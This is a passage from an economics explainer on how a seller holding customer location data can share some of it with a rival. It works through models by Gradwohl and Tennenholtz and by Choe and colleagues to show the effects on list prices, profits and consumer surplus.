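A may have its own reason to avoid a low list price. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz assume that a customer who receives a personal offer from A can no longer buy at A's list price. Choe, Cong and Wang (2022), in *Softening Competition through Unilateral Sharing of Customer Data*, start with the same assumption and suggest that a seller could enforce it by steering its customers' product searches, but they later drop the assumption. If customers can always buy at the uninformed seller's list price, that seller can't charge personal prices above it, so it raises the list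 price.

In the worked example, this argument rules out every list price below 1.00. A wants to charge the customer at its own location 1.00, and a list price of 0.50 would cut its profit from 0.25 to 0.1875. A is again indifferent between list prices above 1.00. The argument therefore eliminates the outcomes that leave consumers unharmed, but A has no incentive to raise the list price to 2.50.

A's list price falls back towards 1.00 if there are customers whom neither seller can identify. Such customers held list prices to t after full sharing in Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's four-group market, and the same reasoning applies if B shares only A's half. A would lose all its sales to unidentified customers at a list price of 2.50, so it would choose 1.00 even if this group were small. The sellers would then jointly earn 1.00 on the identified customers, and those customers would keep 1.75. Consumers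 would still be worse off than with no sharing, but by about 0.25 instead of 0.875.

The most profitable outcome, in which B takes the customer's entire surplus, also requires B to know v, the value she places on the product. In the baseline, B can work out its prices from A's list price and the customer's location alone. If B overestimates v even slightly, she buys nothing. Real sellers would probably leave some margin for error, so customers would keep some of the surplus.

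Gradwohl and Tennenholtz address the problem of multiple equilibria by going back to sharing [ε, 1/2] with a small positive ε. Some customers then pay A's list price, so A has one best list price, t(1 − 2ε). They prove that when customers are evenly spread, both sellers earn strictly more in every equilibrium than they would without sharing. A's list price also equals the highest personal price it charges, so letting customers choose between the two makes no difference.

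The sellers give up a good deal for this certainty, since their joint profit cannot exceed 1.00. A also has little reason to keep the list price high when ε is small. With ε at 0.01, an extra cent on the list price earns A a hundredth of a cent and B half a cent. Cutting the list price from 0.98 to 0.50 would cost A less than 0.005 and B 0.24. A seller in A's position might well cut its price for a reason outside the model, such as attracting attention with a low public price. A has more to lose when ε is larger. With ε at 0.10, cutting to 0.50 would cost A 0.03, and both sellers still earn considerably more than they would without sharing.

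### If the sellers set all their prices at once

Every rule in this section depends on A announcing its list price before B makes its personal offers. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz do not analyze the case where the sellers choose all their prices simultaneously. Montes and colleagues prove that no stable prices exist in that case, but only for a market without sharing. Choe and colleagues find the same problem in their model with sharing, where every equilibrium under simultaneous pricing involves randomized prices.

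The rule that was most profitable for the sellers leaves them worse off than not sharing at all when they set prices simultaneously, because B cannot react if A cuts its list price. When that price is 2.50, B's offers leave its customers with no surplus, so A could cut to 2.00 and win nearly all of B's half of the market. That would bring in about 1.00, four times what A earns from its own customers. A has a similar incentive to cut at every positive list price, because B always leaves its customers just willing to stay. The incentive disappears only at a list price of zero, where B's prices are the same as under full sharing and joint profit is 0.50.

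Keeping back a few customers doesn't solve this problem. With ε at 0.01, A could lower its list price from 0.98 to 0.97 and add about 0.485 to its profit by taking B's half of the market. A list price of zero isn't stable either, since A would want to charge its loyal customers something. The sellers would therefore have to randomize their list prices.

Anderson and colleagues' conjecture that simultaneous pricing would raise list prices does not carry over to the rule that shares [0, 1/2]. Under this rule, the early announcement lets A commit to a high price, knowing that B will respond to any cut before customers can benefit.

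The timing assumption is therefore about how fast B can react. Clavorà Braulin and Valletti (2016) defend it in *Selling customer information to competing firms* on the ground that a seller with detailed data can set prices in real time, during the transaction. Such a seller can match its rival's public price, while a rival without data cannot match individual offers. This is plausible for an online shop that monitors its competitor's website. It is less plausible when B sends offers in advance, such as printed coupons or quotes valid for a month, because A could then lower its list price while B's offers were still in force.

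Nobody has established how much sellers could gain from selective sharing when neither can react to the other. Aguirre and an older paper that reuses Thisse and Vives's title, *On the strategic choice of spatial price policy*, both find randomized prices when only one seller discriminates, but they use this result to study whether sellers would choose to personalize prices. In the older paper, simultaneous pricing has two stable outcomes: both sellers charge a single price, or both discriminate. If the sellers settled on single prices, neither would use B's customer data to set prices, so A would have no reason to buy it.

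## A seller that gives data away without payment

The previous rules maximized the two sellers' combined profit, but Seller B owns the data and cares about its own profit. Choe and colleagues ask which customers' data B would give to Seller A if it could not charge. When customers are evenly spread, B shares the data of about a quarter of them, both sellers earn much more, and nearly every customer pays more.

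The order of moves is the same as before, except that A may now refuse the data. The figures below come from Choe and colleagues' October 2022 draft. *Management Science* published the paper online in February 2023, with the same main conclusions in its abstract.

### Two conditions A must meet

Suppose B shares the locations of customers in [c, d], where c is below 1/4 and d is below 1/2. Choe and colleagues prove that B never gains by sharing several separate groups, so one interval is enough. With t = 1, A charges each customer in this interval a personal price of 1 − 2θ. A then has two sensible choices of list price for everyone else.

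A can set a high list price of 1 − 2c, which only the loyal customers to the left of c will pay. This earns it c(1 − 2c) from them.

A can instead set a list price low enough to also win some customers to the right of d. At a list price of p, it can keep customers as far as 1/2 − p/2. Customers in the shared interval pay personal prices, so A sells to 1/2 − p/2 − (d − c) customers at the list price. Its best low price is 1/2 − (d − c), at which it earns (1 − 2(d − c))²/8 from them.

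The low price is always below the 0.50 that A charged before sharing, so B loses if A chooses it. B's first condition is therefore that A must prefer the high list price:

c(1 − 2c) ≥ (1 − 2(d − c))²/8.

The second condition is that A must accept the data. It earns 0.125 if it refuses, and its total profit if it accepts and sets the high price is d − d² − c², so

d − d² − c² ≥ 1/8.

B sells to everyone to the right of d at personalized prices of 2θ − 2c, which earns it 1 − d² − 2c(1 − d). B wants both c and d to be small, because a smaller c means a higher list price at A and a smaller d means B keeps more customers. But if c is too small, A earns little from its loyal customers at the high price, and if the interval is too narrow, A has more to gain from the low price.

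Sharing too little data can therefore be worse for B than sharing none. If B shared only [0.03, 0.25], A would earn 0.028 from a high list price and 0.039 from a low one, so it would set its list price at 0.28. B's profit would then fall from 0.5625 to about 0.41.

### What B chooses

When customers are evenly spread, B's best choice is to share its data on customers located in approximately [0.03, 0.29]. A raises its list price from 0.50 to 0.94. B's profit rises from 0.5625 to 0.87, and A's from 0.125 to 0.21.

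The first condition determines this choice. A gains 0.08 without paying anything because B has to give A enough customers to make the high list price worthwhile. B gives up the customers between 0.25 and 0.29, whom it served before. Under the best rule that let B keep them, it would share data on customers in [0.05, 0.25] and earn 0.8625, slightly less than it earns by giving them up.

At B's preferred rule, A is indifferent between list prices of 0.94 and 0.24. If A chose 0.24, B's profit would fall to 0.38, so a cautious B would share slightly different data. Sharing [0.04, 0.30] makes the high price strictly better for A and lowers B's profit by only about 0.02. The result therefore doesn't depend on A breaking a tie in B's favor.

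Both sellers gain at customers' expense. The sellers' joint profit is 1.078 and travel costs average 0.293, so consumer surplus falls from v − 1 to about v − 1.37. In the worked example, it falls from 2.00 to 1.63, below the 1.75 customers would get if neither seller had data.

| Customer's location | Did B share her data? | Seller and price before | Seller and price after | Change in her surplus |
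|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | No | A, 0.50 | A, 0.94 | −0.44 |
| 0.1 | Yes | A, 0.50 | A, 0.80 | −0.30 |
| 0.27 | Yes | B, 0.04 | A, 0.46 | +0.04 |
| 0.4 | No | B, 0.30 | B, 0.74 | −0.44 |
| 0.8 | No | B, 1.10 | B, 1.54 | −0.44 |

The only customers who gain are those who switch to A. They make up about 4 percent of the market, and none gains more than 0.09.

### A "fat-cat" strategy

Choe and colleagues call this a fat-cat strategy. Fudenberg and Tirole introduced the term in 1984 for an incumbent that overinvests to commit itself to competing less aggressively after a rival enters. This is profitable when each seller's best response to a rival's higher price is to raise its own. B also gives away data to soften competition, but the gift makes A less aggressive rather than B.

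The gift works as a commitment because B hands over the data before A sets its list price. In slides for a December 2022 talk, Choe and colleagues summarize their advice to withhold data on A's most loyal customers as "Release the hostage except the most important one".

A seller may also give data away for reasons unrelated to personalized prices. In *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets*, a specialist company shares data with a larger rival that is entering its market. The rival uses the data to improve its product instead of investing in quality itself. It therefore benefits when the specialist keeps collecting data, which also softens competition.

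### Other distributions of customers

Choe and colleagues prove that B's best rule lowers total consumer surplus for every distribution of customers with a monotone hazard rate. Under this condition, the density of customers at a point on the line, divided by the share of customers between A and that point, must fall steadily as the point moves away from A. (The paper places the sellers the other way round, so its equivalent ratio, f/(1 − F), must rise.) The ratio measures what proportion of its customers A would lose through a small price increase, and the condition ensures that A has a single best list price when no data is shared. An even spread of customers satisfies the condition, as do many single-peaked distributions.

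The reason consumers lose is easiest to see when B gives up some customers, as it does in the uniform case. A charges each customer who switches the travel cost she saves, so she gains only what she used to pay B. Her gain equals the revenue B loses from her, so the total loss to consumers equals the increase in B's profit plus the extra revenue A collects from its existing customers. B's profit must rise, or B would not share its data, and A's revenue from its existing customers rises because they all pay more. In the uniform case, these increases are 0.31 and 0.06, respectively.

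With some distributions, B's best rule instead lets it take customers from A, and every customer is worse off. Those who stay with their seller pay more, and those who move to B face a higher total of price and travel than they did at A.

Total surplus depends only on travel, since everyone buys. It rises if B gives up customers who live closer to A and falls if B wins more of them. Choe and colleagues calculated B's best rule for five distributions:

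| Where customers are | A's customers before sharing | Data B shares | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0 to 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.29 | Rises |
| Slightly more at both ends | 0 to 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.28 | Rises |
| Peak at 0.75, nearer B | 0 to 0.39 | 0.02 to 0.50 | Rises |
| Thinning out from B towards A | 0 to 0.33 | 0.01 to 0.50 | Rises |
| Crowded close to A | 0 to 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.17 | Falls |

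In the last case, A has so many loyal customers that it finds a high list price attractive even without much help from B. B can therefore keep its data on the customers between 0.17 and 0.19 and win them from A. In the family of distributions that includes this case and the even spread, B starts to take customers from A once about 77 percent of the market is nearer to A.

Choe and colleagues conclude that regulators should not automatically oppose such sharing, because its effect on total surplus is mixed. That conclusion holds only if regulators value a dollar of profit as much as a dollar of consumer surplus. With an even spread, total surplus rises by only 0.02 while consumers lose 0.37.

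### Banning steering

These results assume that A can steer customers with personal offers away from its list price. In the model of Choe and colleagues, banning such steering to protect consumers makes them worse off.

If A can't steer customers, those with a personal offer can also buy at A's list price. Cutting that price to win customers farther away then earns A at most 0.125, the same as refusing the data. B therefore no longer has to share data on extra customers to keep A's list price high. It only has to leave A with a profit of 0.125, which it can do most cheaply by sharing data on A's most loyal customers, who are worth the most to A. The shared interval runs from 0 to d, where d − d² = 1/8, so d is about 0.146.

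A charges these customers personal prices of up to 1.00. It needs a list price of at least 1.00 so that they can't buy for less at the list price, which nobody pays. B takes over the customers between 0.146 and 0.25, whom A used to serve, and charges all its customers more. If A's list price is exactly 1.00, B's profit rises to 0.98 and consumer surplus falls to 1.52, from 1.63 when A can steer. A higher list price would leave consumers with even less. Total surplus is also lower than without sharing, because more customers buy from the farther shop.

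A gains nothing from this arrangement, so it might refuse. If data were shared up to 0.16 instead, A would gain about 0.01 and B would lose less than half of that. Without data sharing, A would have no personal offers and the ban would make no difference.

### If A can only set group prices

Seller A may lack the software or expertise to calculate a price for each customer. Choe and colleagues consider a version in which A charges one price to everyone in the shared group and another to everyone else. Economists call this third-degree price discrimination, which is much more common than individual pricing.

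With an even spread, B shares the same data and earns the same profit. A sets its group price at 0.42, low enough to keep the least loyal customer in the group, and its profit falls from 0.21 to 0.14. Consumer surplus is 1.70, still below the 2.00 without sharing.

Everyone in the shared group, including the customers who were already buying from A, now gains 0.08 compared with no sharing. The other 74 percent of customers, whose data B kept to itself, each lose 0.44.

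When very few customers are close to A, it may earn too little from group prices to make the data worth accepting, so B has to adjust its offer. For several single-peaked distributions, Choe and colleagues find that B shares data on a narrower interval, withholding data on more of A's loyal customers. They describe the overall effect of group pricing on consumer surplus as ambiguous across markets, so the proof that consumers always lose applies only when A can set individual prices.

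### Less data and more sellers

B can still benefit from giving data away if it lacks data on A's most loyal customers, which it would not share anyway, or if A already knows some of them. In the second case, A's prices for the customers it recognizes don't affect its list price, and B can share data on an interval of customers a little farther along the line.

B can gain from giving data away even if it charges every customer the same price. Suppose v = 1.8. Without sharing, both sellers charge 1.00 and each earns 0.50. If B shares [0.4, 0.5], there is an equilibrium in which B charges 1.30 and A's list price is 1.40. B's profit rises to 0.65 and A's to about 0.70, while consumer surplus falls from 0.55 to about 0.21. Choe and colleagues construct equilibria of this kind only for v between 1.45 and 2.28. At higher values, such as the 3 in the worked example, each seller would be tempted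 to cut its price and take the other's customers.

Another example has three sellers spaced evenly around a circle of length 1, where only one seller has data. The informed seller gives each rival the data on customers who are located between the two of them and already buy from that rival. The two rivals then use their list prices only to compete with each other for customers on the far side of the circle, and both raise those prices from 0.22 to 0.33. The informed seller's profit rises from 0.15 to 0.22, and each rival's rises from 0.05 to 0.07. No customer changes seller, so the sellers' gains come entirely from higher prices.

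### If B can charge for the data

When A can pay, B chooses the rule with the highest joint profit and charges A for its entire gain. Choe and colleagues calculate that B then shares data on consumers in the interval of about [0.016, 0.34]. B's profit rises to 0.96, including a payment of about 0.10, and A's profit returns to 0.125. Joint profit is 1.087, only 0.01 higher than with free sharing, so the payment mostly changes how the sellers divide it. Consumers are very slightly better off because a few more of them buy from the nearer shop.

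| Arrangement | Data B shares | A's profit | B's profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | None | 0.125 | 0.563 | 2.00 | 2.69 |
| Free sharing | 0.03 to 0.29 | 0.206 | 0.872 | 1.63 | 2.71 |
| Free sharing, A sets group prices | 0.03 to 0.29 | 0.137 | 0.872 | 1.70 | 2.71 |
| Free sharing, no steering | 0 to 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.979 | 1.52 | 2.63 |
| Sharing for payment | 0.02 to 0.34 | 0.125 | 0.962 | 1.64 | 2.72 |

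Gradwohl and Tennenholtz also allow payment and study the same market, but the most profitable rule they find shares [0, 1/2] and earns the sellers 1.625. The results differ because the two papers treat a list price that no customer pays differently. The 1.625 figure depends on such a price being set at 2.50, whereas Choe and colleagues, in their main model, tie A's list price to the last customer who pays it, so it cannot exceed 1.00.

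At a list price of 1.00, sharing data on all the customers in [0, 1/2] would earn the sellers only 1.00 in total. They earn more if B keeps the customers between 0.34 and 1/2, because B can charge most of them more than A could. B then also has to withhold data on a few of A's loyal customers. Otherwise A would earn nothing from a high list price and would cut it to compete for the customers B kept.

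The result of 1.087 is close to 1.125, which Gradwohl and Tennenholtz show is the most the sellers could earn with a list price of 1.00 or less. It is also the more realistic estimate of what sellers could achieve, since A has customers who pay its high list price. Choe and colleagues also accept an unused list price in their version without steering, where any list price of at least 1.00 works, so the risk such a price poses to consumers arises in more than one paper.

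### Incomplete coverage

Sharing data for free benefits B only if the sellers compete. If the product is worth so little to customers that some of those between the two shops buy from neither, a higher list price at A doesn't let B charge more. B then has no reason to give its data away, though it could still sell it.

In the earlier example with v = 0.5, A charges 0.25 and customers between 1/4 and 1/2 buy nothing. If B shares data on only those customers, A can sell to each of them at the highest price she would pay. A's profit rises from 0.0625 to about 0.094, and no customer's surplus changes. Sharing all the data in that market reduced consumer surplus to zero, so consumers in this example are better off with selective sharing.

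### Entry by a new seller

The comparisons so far assume that A is in the market. A may have to pay a fixed cost to enter, and it will enter only if it expects to earn more than that cost. In the single-period version in their slides, Choe and colleagues note that A earns 0.125 after entering if B keeps its data and 0.21 if B shares it.

Suppose entry costs 0.15. If A expects no data, it stays out, and B is a monopolist that knows every customer's location and leaves consumers no surplus. If A expects B to share, it enters, and consumer surplus in the worked example is 1.63. Sharing therefore benefits consumers here, although the same rule harms them when A is already in the market. A ban on sharing would protect them in that case, but here it would keep A out and leave them with a monopoly.

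B would earn 2.50 as a monopolist, so it would like to promise never to share. The promise is not credible, because A can foresee that once it has entered, sharing will raise B's profit from 0.5625 to 0.87.

The draft extends the analysis to two periods, in which A also learns about the customers it serves in the first period. Without sharing, A sets a lower list price in the first period, 0.40 instead of 0.50, to win customers whose data it can use later. B's best response is to share slightly less data, covering about [0.06, 0.29]. Choe and colleagues find that A would pay up to 0.572 to enter if B had no data, 0.35 if B had data but could not share it, and 0.431 if B could share it. The prospect of free data therefore offsets a little over a third of the entry barrier that B's data creates.

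## Sharing rules that leave no consumer worse off

Under most of the selective rules described so far, the sellers gain at customers' expense because A's list price rises. The sellers can also profit by saving customers unnecessary travel. In the no-sharing baseline, customers between 1/4 and 1/2 buy from B although A is closer, which wastes t/16 in travel costs. If B tells A where some of these customers are, A can win them back, and the savings can be divided so that nobody loses. In *Pareto-Improving Data-Sharing*, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz identify the rule of this kind that earns the sellers the most and the one that benefits consumers the most.

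### The most profitable rule that harms nobody

Suppose for now that A's list price stays at 0.50. Whether B should share a customer's location then depends only on the direct effect.

A sharing rule that harms nobody has to leave out data on customers to the left of 1/4, because A would charge them more than 0.50 if it could recognize them. The sellers also have no reason to share data on customers to the right of 1/2, because B would have to cut its prices for them and A still wouldn't win any of them.

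Customers between 1/4 and 1/2 would switch to A, which is close enough to win them even if B charged nothing. The customer at 0.35 pays B 0.20 in the baseline. She would pay A 0.30 but save 0.30 in travel, leaving her 0.20 better off. A would gain 0.30 and B would lose 0.20.

The customer at 0.45 would gain more, 0.40, but A could charge her only 0.10 while B would lose 0.40. The sellers are better off leaving her with B. For any customer in this range, joint profit changes by A's new price minus B's old one:

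(1 − 2θ) − (2θ − 1/2) = 3/2 − 4θ.

This is positive below 3/8 and negative above it. The most profitable rule that harms nobody therefore shares data on only the customers in [1/4, 3/8).

Over this interval, A's personal prices fall from 0.50 to 0.25 and average 0.375. The interval contains an eighth of the market, so A gains 3/64. The prices B used to charge there rose from zero to 0.25 and averaged 0.125, so B loses 1/64. Customers also gain 1/64, because A charges them only the travel cost they save by switching from B, and they keep what they used to pay B.

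| | No sharing | B shares [1/4, 3/8) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's profit before payment | 0.125 | 0.172 | +3t/64 |
| B's profit before payment | 0.563 | 0.547 | −t/64 |
| Joint profit | 0.688 | 0.719 | +t/32 |
| Consumer surplus | 2.000 | 2.016 | +t/64 |

B loses t/64 by sharing this data and A gains 3t/64, so B will accept no less than t/64 for it and A will pay no more than 3t/64. If B makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it charges 3t/64 and its profit rises to 0.594. If A makes the offer, it pays t/64 and keeps a profit of 0.156.

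These sums are small. The sellers' joint gain of 0.031 is a thirtieth of what they could gain by sharing [0, 1/2] with A's list price at 2.50. The sellers would not choose the harmless rule on their own, but they might if they needed customers' consent to share data.

### Why A's list price stays at t/2

A is free to change its list price once it has the data, so the assumption that it stays at 0.50 needs checking.

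A higher list price would drive away some of the customers to the left of 1/4. B has shared none of their locations, so A would lose as many of them as it would without sharing. Since 0.50 was already A's most profitable price, a higher price would not increase its profit.

Sharing makes a lower list price less attractive to A. Without sharing, a cut to 0.40 would have brought in the customers between 0.25 and 0.30. With sharing, A already serves them at personal prices, so the same cut would bring in nobody and cost A 0.10 on every list-price sale. To reach anyone new, A would have to cut its list price below 0.25, where it would earn at most about 0.06 from list-price customers instead of 0.125.

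The same argument applies to any group of customers between 1/4 and 1/2. None of them paid A's list price, so A had not been keeping that price low to retain them.

This outcome is also more robust than the one in which B shares [0, 1/2] and nobody pays A's list price. Here, a quarter of the market pays A's list price, and A strictly prefers setting it at 0.50 to any other level. A's personal prices never exceed the list price, so the outcome is the same whether or not customers with a personal offer may buy at the list price instead.

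Starting below 1/4, however, can harm consumers. If B shares data on customers in [0.24, 3/8), the least loyal customer who still pays the list price is at 0.24, and A can raise that price to 0.52 without losing her. Nearly nine in ten customers pay more, and total consumer surplus falls slightly below its level without sharing. If B starts at 0.26, the list price stays at 0.50 and customers keep almost all of their gain. A cautious rule would therefore start sharing slightly above 1/4. The sellers would prefer to start below 1/4, because starting at 0.24 raises their joint profit from 0.719 to 0.736.

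### Markets with uneven customers

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz extend the rule to any distribution of customers in *Selling Data to a Competitor*. Without sharing, A sets a list price of pA and sells to customers up to μ = 1/2 − pA/(2t). B should then share the data of customers from μ to the point halfway between μ and 1/2. When customers are spread evenly along the line, μ is 1/4 and the halfway point is 3/8.

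The halfway point does not depend on how many customers are at each location, because it comes from comparing what the two sellers would earn from a single customer. The distribution matters only because it affects A's list price. With the density 6θ(1 − θ), most customers are near the middle, so A has more to gain from a low price. Without sharing, it charges about 0.37 and wins customers up to 0.317. B would share data on those from 0.317 to 0.408. A would gain about 0.035, B would lose 0.012, and consumers would gain 0.012.

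To show that no other harmless rule earns more, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz list the ways a customer can avoid a loss. She may stay with her seller and pay no more than before. She may move to the nearer seller, if any price increase is no larger than the travel she saves. Or she may move to the farther seller for a price cut that outweighs the longer trip, but this would waste travel and reduce joint profit. The best rule must therefore leave A's existing customers with A and those in B's half with B, so only customers between μ and 1/2 can usefully change sellers.

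The list price also has to stay the same, because a higher one would harm the customers who pay it and a lower one would earn the sellers less.

### Giving consumers all the gain

If B shares [1/4, 1/2), every customer who was making a needlessly long trip moves to A. The sharing now includes customers like the one at 0.45, on whom B loses more than A gains. A's profit rises by t/16 to 0.1875 and B's falls by t/16 to 0.50, so joint profit is the same as without sharing. Consumers receive the whole saving of t/16, and their surplus rises to v − 15t/16, or 2.0625. (The 2022 paper prints this as v − 15t/6, which is a misprint.)

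No rule that both sellers would accept can give consumers a surplus of more than v − 15t/16. Total surplus is highest when everyone buys from the nearer shop, at v − t/4, and the sellers must together keep at least the 11t/16 they earn without sharing.

A would have to pay B exactly t/16, and neither seller would then be better off. In practice, one of them would probably need some gain to bother with the deal. B can provide it by ending the shared interval somewhere between 3/8 and 1/2:

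| Data B shares | Lowest payment B accepts | Highest payment A offers | Joint gain | Consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 to 3/8 | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 1/4 to 7/16 | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.063 |

Extending the interval to 7/16 reduces the sellers' joint gain by a quarter and more than doubles what consumers get. A regulator that can influence where sharing stops could therefore help consumers a lot at little cost to the sellers.

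Customers would choose a similar pattern themselves. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) studies the same line, but each customer decides which seller may learn her location. In one equilibrium, the half of customers nearest the middle tell both sellers, and the rest tell only the farther one. The farther seller offers its product to the rest for free, and the nearer seller, which knows only that they are somewhere close by, charges them 0.50 in the units of the worked example, which is more than customers in the middle pay.

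In A's half of the line, these prices are identical to those when B shares [1/4, 1/2). Loyal customers cannot be told apart and pay 0.50, while more flexible ones gain by being recognized. In B's half, however, B already knows its loyal customers and charges them up to 1.50. Ali and colleagues compare their result with a market where neither seller has data, and find that every customer gains. Sharing [1/4, 3/8) leaves some customers worse off than in that market, because those to the right of 3/4 still pay B more than the 1.00 they would pay there. The rule harms nobody relative to no sharing, but it does not undo the harm that B's existing data already causes.

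### Is "no consumer loses" the right standard?

Economists use "Pareto improvement" for several different tests. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, count only firms' gains and losses. In their model, companies pool training data to make better predictions, and a more accurate company attracts more customers. An arrangement is Pareto-optimal if no other would make one firm better off without hurting another, which in this model means that at least one firm receives all the data. They define "social welfare" as the sum of the firms' profits. The model has no prices, and they do not calculate consumer surplus.

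*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* is about competition in quality, where better data may well help customers too. When sellers compete on price, the rule that costs consumers 0.875 would pass a test based only on firms' outcomes.

*The Source of Data Value* includes consumers, but as a group. Its Pareto improvements leave the platform, each seller and total consumer surplus no worse off, and the paper points out that some individual buyers may still pay more. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz require that no single customer lose. These tests give different verdicts on the line:

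| Data B shares | A's list price | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus | Customers who lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.688 | 2.000 | 2.688 | – |
| 1/4 to 3/8 | 0.50 | 0.719 | 2.016 | 2.734 | None |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.688 | 2.063 | 2.750 | None |
| 0.22 to 1/2 | 0.56 | 0.732 | 2.018 | 2.750 | 75% |
| 0 to 1/2 | 2.50 | 1.625 | 1.125 | 2.750 | 75% |
| All | Unused | 0.500 | 2.250 | 2.750 | 25% |

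Total surplus is a poor guide here, because it is the same for four of these rules, including the best and the worst for consumers.

The hard case is the rule that shares [0.22, 1/2). Sharing [ε, 1/2) raises both joint profit and total consumer surplus when ε is between about 0.207 and 0.25. When ε is between about 0.218 and 0.229, the sellers earn more than they do by sharing [1/4, 3/8), which harms no consumer, and consumers as a group are slightly better off too. Someone who did not know where on the line she would be, and cared only about her average surplus, would therefore choose [0.22, 1/2) over [1/4, 3/8).

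The totals don't show that the sellers' gain comes entirely from customers who end up worse off. The customers who switch to A gain a total of 0.0625, which equals the entire saving in travel. The other three quarters of the market lose a total of 0.0441, which is also the sellers' joint gain. Under this kind of rule, the sellers' gain equals these customers' loss for every ε below 1/4.

Compensating those customers would therefore use up the sellers' whole gain, and the result would be the same as sharing [1/4, 1/2). When B shares [1/4, 3/8), by contrast, the sellers' gain comes from customers having to travel less.

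A test based on total consumer surplus would also be difficult to enforce. The sellers' joint profit rises as ε falls, so they would push for the smallest value they could get away with, and consumers as a group already lose at ε = 0.20. Under the stricter test, the sellers have no interest in going above 3/8, so only the lower limit of 1/4 needs to be enforced.

There are reasons to be less strict. Starting the shared interval slightly to the left of 1/4 would fail the test even if it cost each customer only a fraction of a cent. People also buy many products, so a customer who loses a little because she is close to one coffee seller may gain when she buys shoes. Her average surplus then matters more to her than her surplus from any one purchase.

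The strict test would also reject full sharing, which benefits consumers as a whole more than any of the other rules but raises prices for the quarter of the market closest to A. The sellers would never agree to full sharing, so it matters only if a government considers requiring it. The strict test would be wrong for that decision because it would let some customers' losses block a gain for consumers as a whole. Requiring that no customer lose seems the better test for deals that sellers propose themselves, since any gain that doesn't come from saved travel is at someone else's expense.

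Under a related requirement in European competition law, Article 101(3) of the EU treaty, an agreement that restricts competition can be lawful only if consumers receive a fair share of its benefits. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Should European competition law only care about clean air for Europeans*, the European Commission's guidelines interpret this to mean that the agreement must "at least compensate" its direct or indirect users for any harm. The rule that shares [0.22, 1/2) would meet this standard if users are considered as a group, but not if each is considered separately. In *What is a fair share for consumers in Article 101(3) TFEU?*, the Dutch competition authority (ACM) treats that choice as open to debate, asking whether the consumers who are worse off must receive full compensation. Both texts are about sustainability agreements, not data sharing.

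### When both sellers hold data

So far, A has had only money to offer. If each seller knows some customers whom the other does not, they can exchange data instead.

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz study such exchanges in their market with four equal groups of customers: those known only to seller A, only to seller B, to both, and to neither. A seller's list price now competes with the rival's list price for customers neither seller knows, and with the rival's personal offers for customers only the rival knows.

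With t = 1, A's revenue from its list price is

(pA/4) × (1 + pB/2 − pA),

which is highest at pA = 1/2 + pB/4. The same holds for B, so both list prices are 2/3. This lies between 0.50, the best price against a fully informed rival, and 1.00, the price when neither seller knows anything.

Each seller earns 25t/72, about 0.347, from three sources:

- 0.174 from customers whom it alone knows, since it can beat the rival's list price of 2/3 for five sixths of them;
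- 0.111 from customers who pay its list price;
- 0.0625 from customers whom both sellers know, who pay only for the travel they save.

Average consumer surplus is v − t, or 2.00 in the worked example.

Some customers of each seller travel farther than necessary. Among customers whom only B knows, A's list price attracts only those to the left of 1/6, so B wins everyone from 1/6 to 1/2, even though they are closer to A. Among customers whom only A knows, A wins those between 1/2 and 5/6, who are closer to B.

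The remedy is a swap in which B gives A its data on the customers in [1/6, 1/3) whom A does not know, and A gives B its data on those in (2/3, 5/6] whom B does not know. The endpoints follow the earlier pattern, with 1/3 halfway between 1/6 and 1/2. Each seller gains 1/48 on the customers it learns about and loses 1/144 on those it gives up. Each seller's profit therefore rises by t/72, from 0.347 to 0.361, without either paying the other. Consumers gain t/72 in total, and no consumer pays more, because both list prices stay at 2/3 for the same reason that A's stayed at 0.50 in the one-way case.

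Full sharing in this market, by contrast, lowers both sellers' profits and raises both list prices to 1.00.

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz show that both sellers gain from a swap if their data holdings differ by at most a factor of three. The limit is three because a seller that receives data gains three times as much as its rival loses by giving it. On the shared interval, the receiving seller's personal prices fall from its list price to half of it, so they average three quarters of the list price. The prices that the giving seller loses rise from zero to half that list price, so they average one quarter of it. The one-way rule has the same ratio, with A gaining 3t/64 and B losing t/64.

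A seller can therefore give away up to about three times as much data as it gets back and still profit. Suppose B alone knows three eighths of customers and A alone knows one eighth, with the other two groups unchanged. After the swap, A's profit rises by about 0.025 and B's by only about 0.002. If the imbalance were much greater, A would also have to pay B, and if A had no data, it could offer only money.

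Customers whom neither seller knows can buy only at list prices, which limits how far those prices can rise. In this market, a third of all customers pay a list price both before and after the swap, so list prices never go unused.

They limit the harm from sharing without preventing it. Suppose the sellers exchange more data, with B giving A everything that only B knows about customers in A's half, and A doing the same for customers in B's half. The sellers then use their list prices to compete only for the unidentified customers, and both prices rise to 1.00. Each seller's profit increases to 0.4375, and consumer surplus falls from 2.00 to 1.875. The unidentified customers each pay 0.33 more, although neither seller holds any data about them. Customers who remain known only to the seller nearer to them also pay 0.33 more, because their alternative is to buy at the rival's list price.

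### The list price determines who loses

In the market where only B starts with data, any customer whose location B keeps to itself has a surplus of

v − pA − tθ.

This holds whichever seller she buys from, so sharing can harm her only by raising A's list price.

When B shares a customer's location, both sellers bid for her and she no longer depends on the list price. She does at least as well as before unless she was already one of A's customers, who are located to the left of 1/4. If B leaves those customers out of the shared data, some customer loses if and only if sharing raises A's list price.

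Whether the list price rises depends on which customers stop paying it. It rises if B gives A the locations of A's least loyal customers but withholds those of the rest. This happens when B shares the locations in [0.22, 1/2) and, on a larger scale, under the rules that Choe and colleagues study. The list price does not change if B shares only the locations of customers B was already serving.

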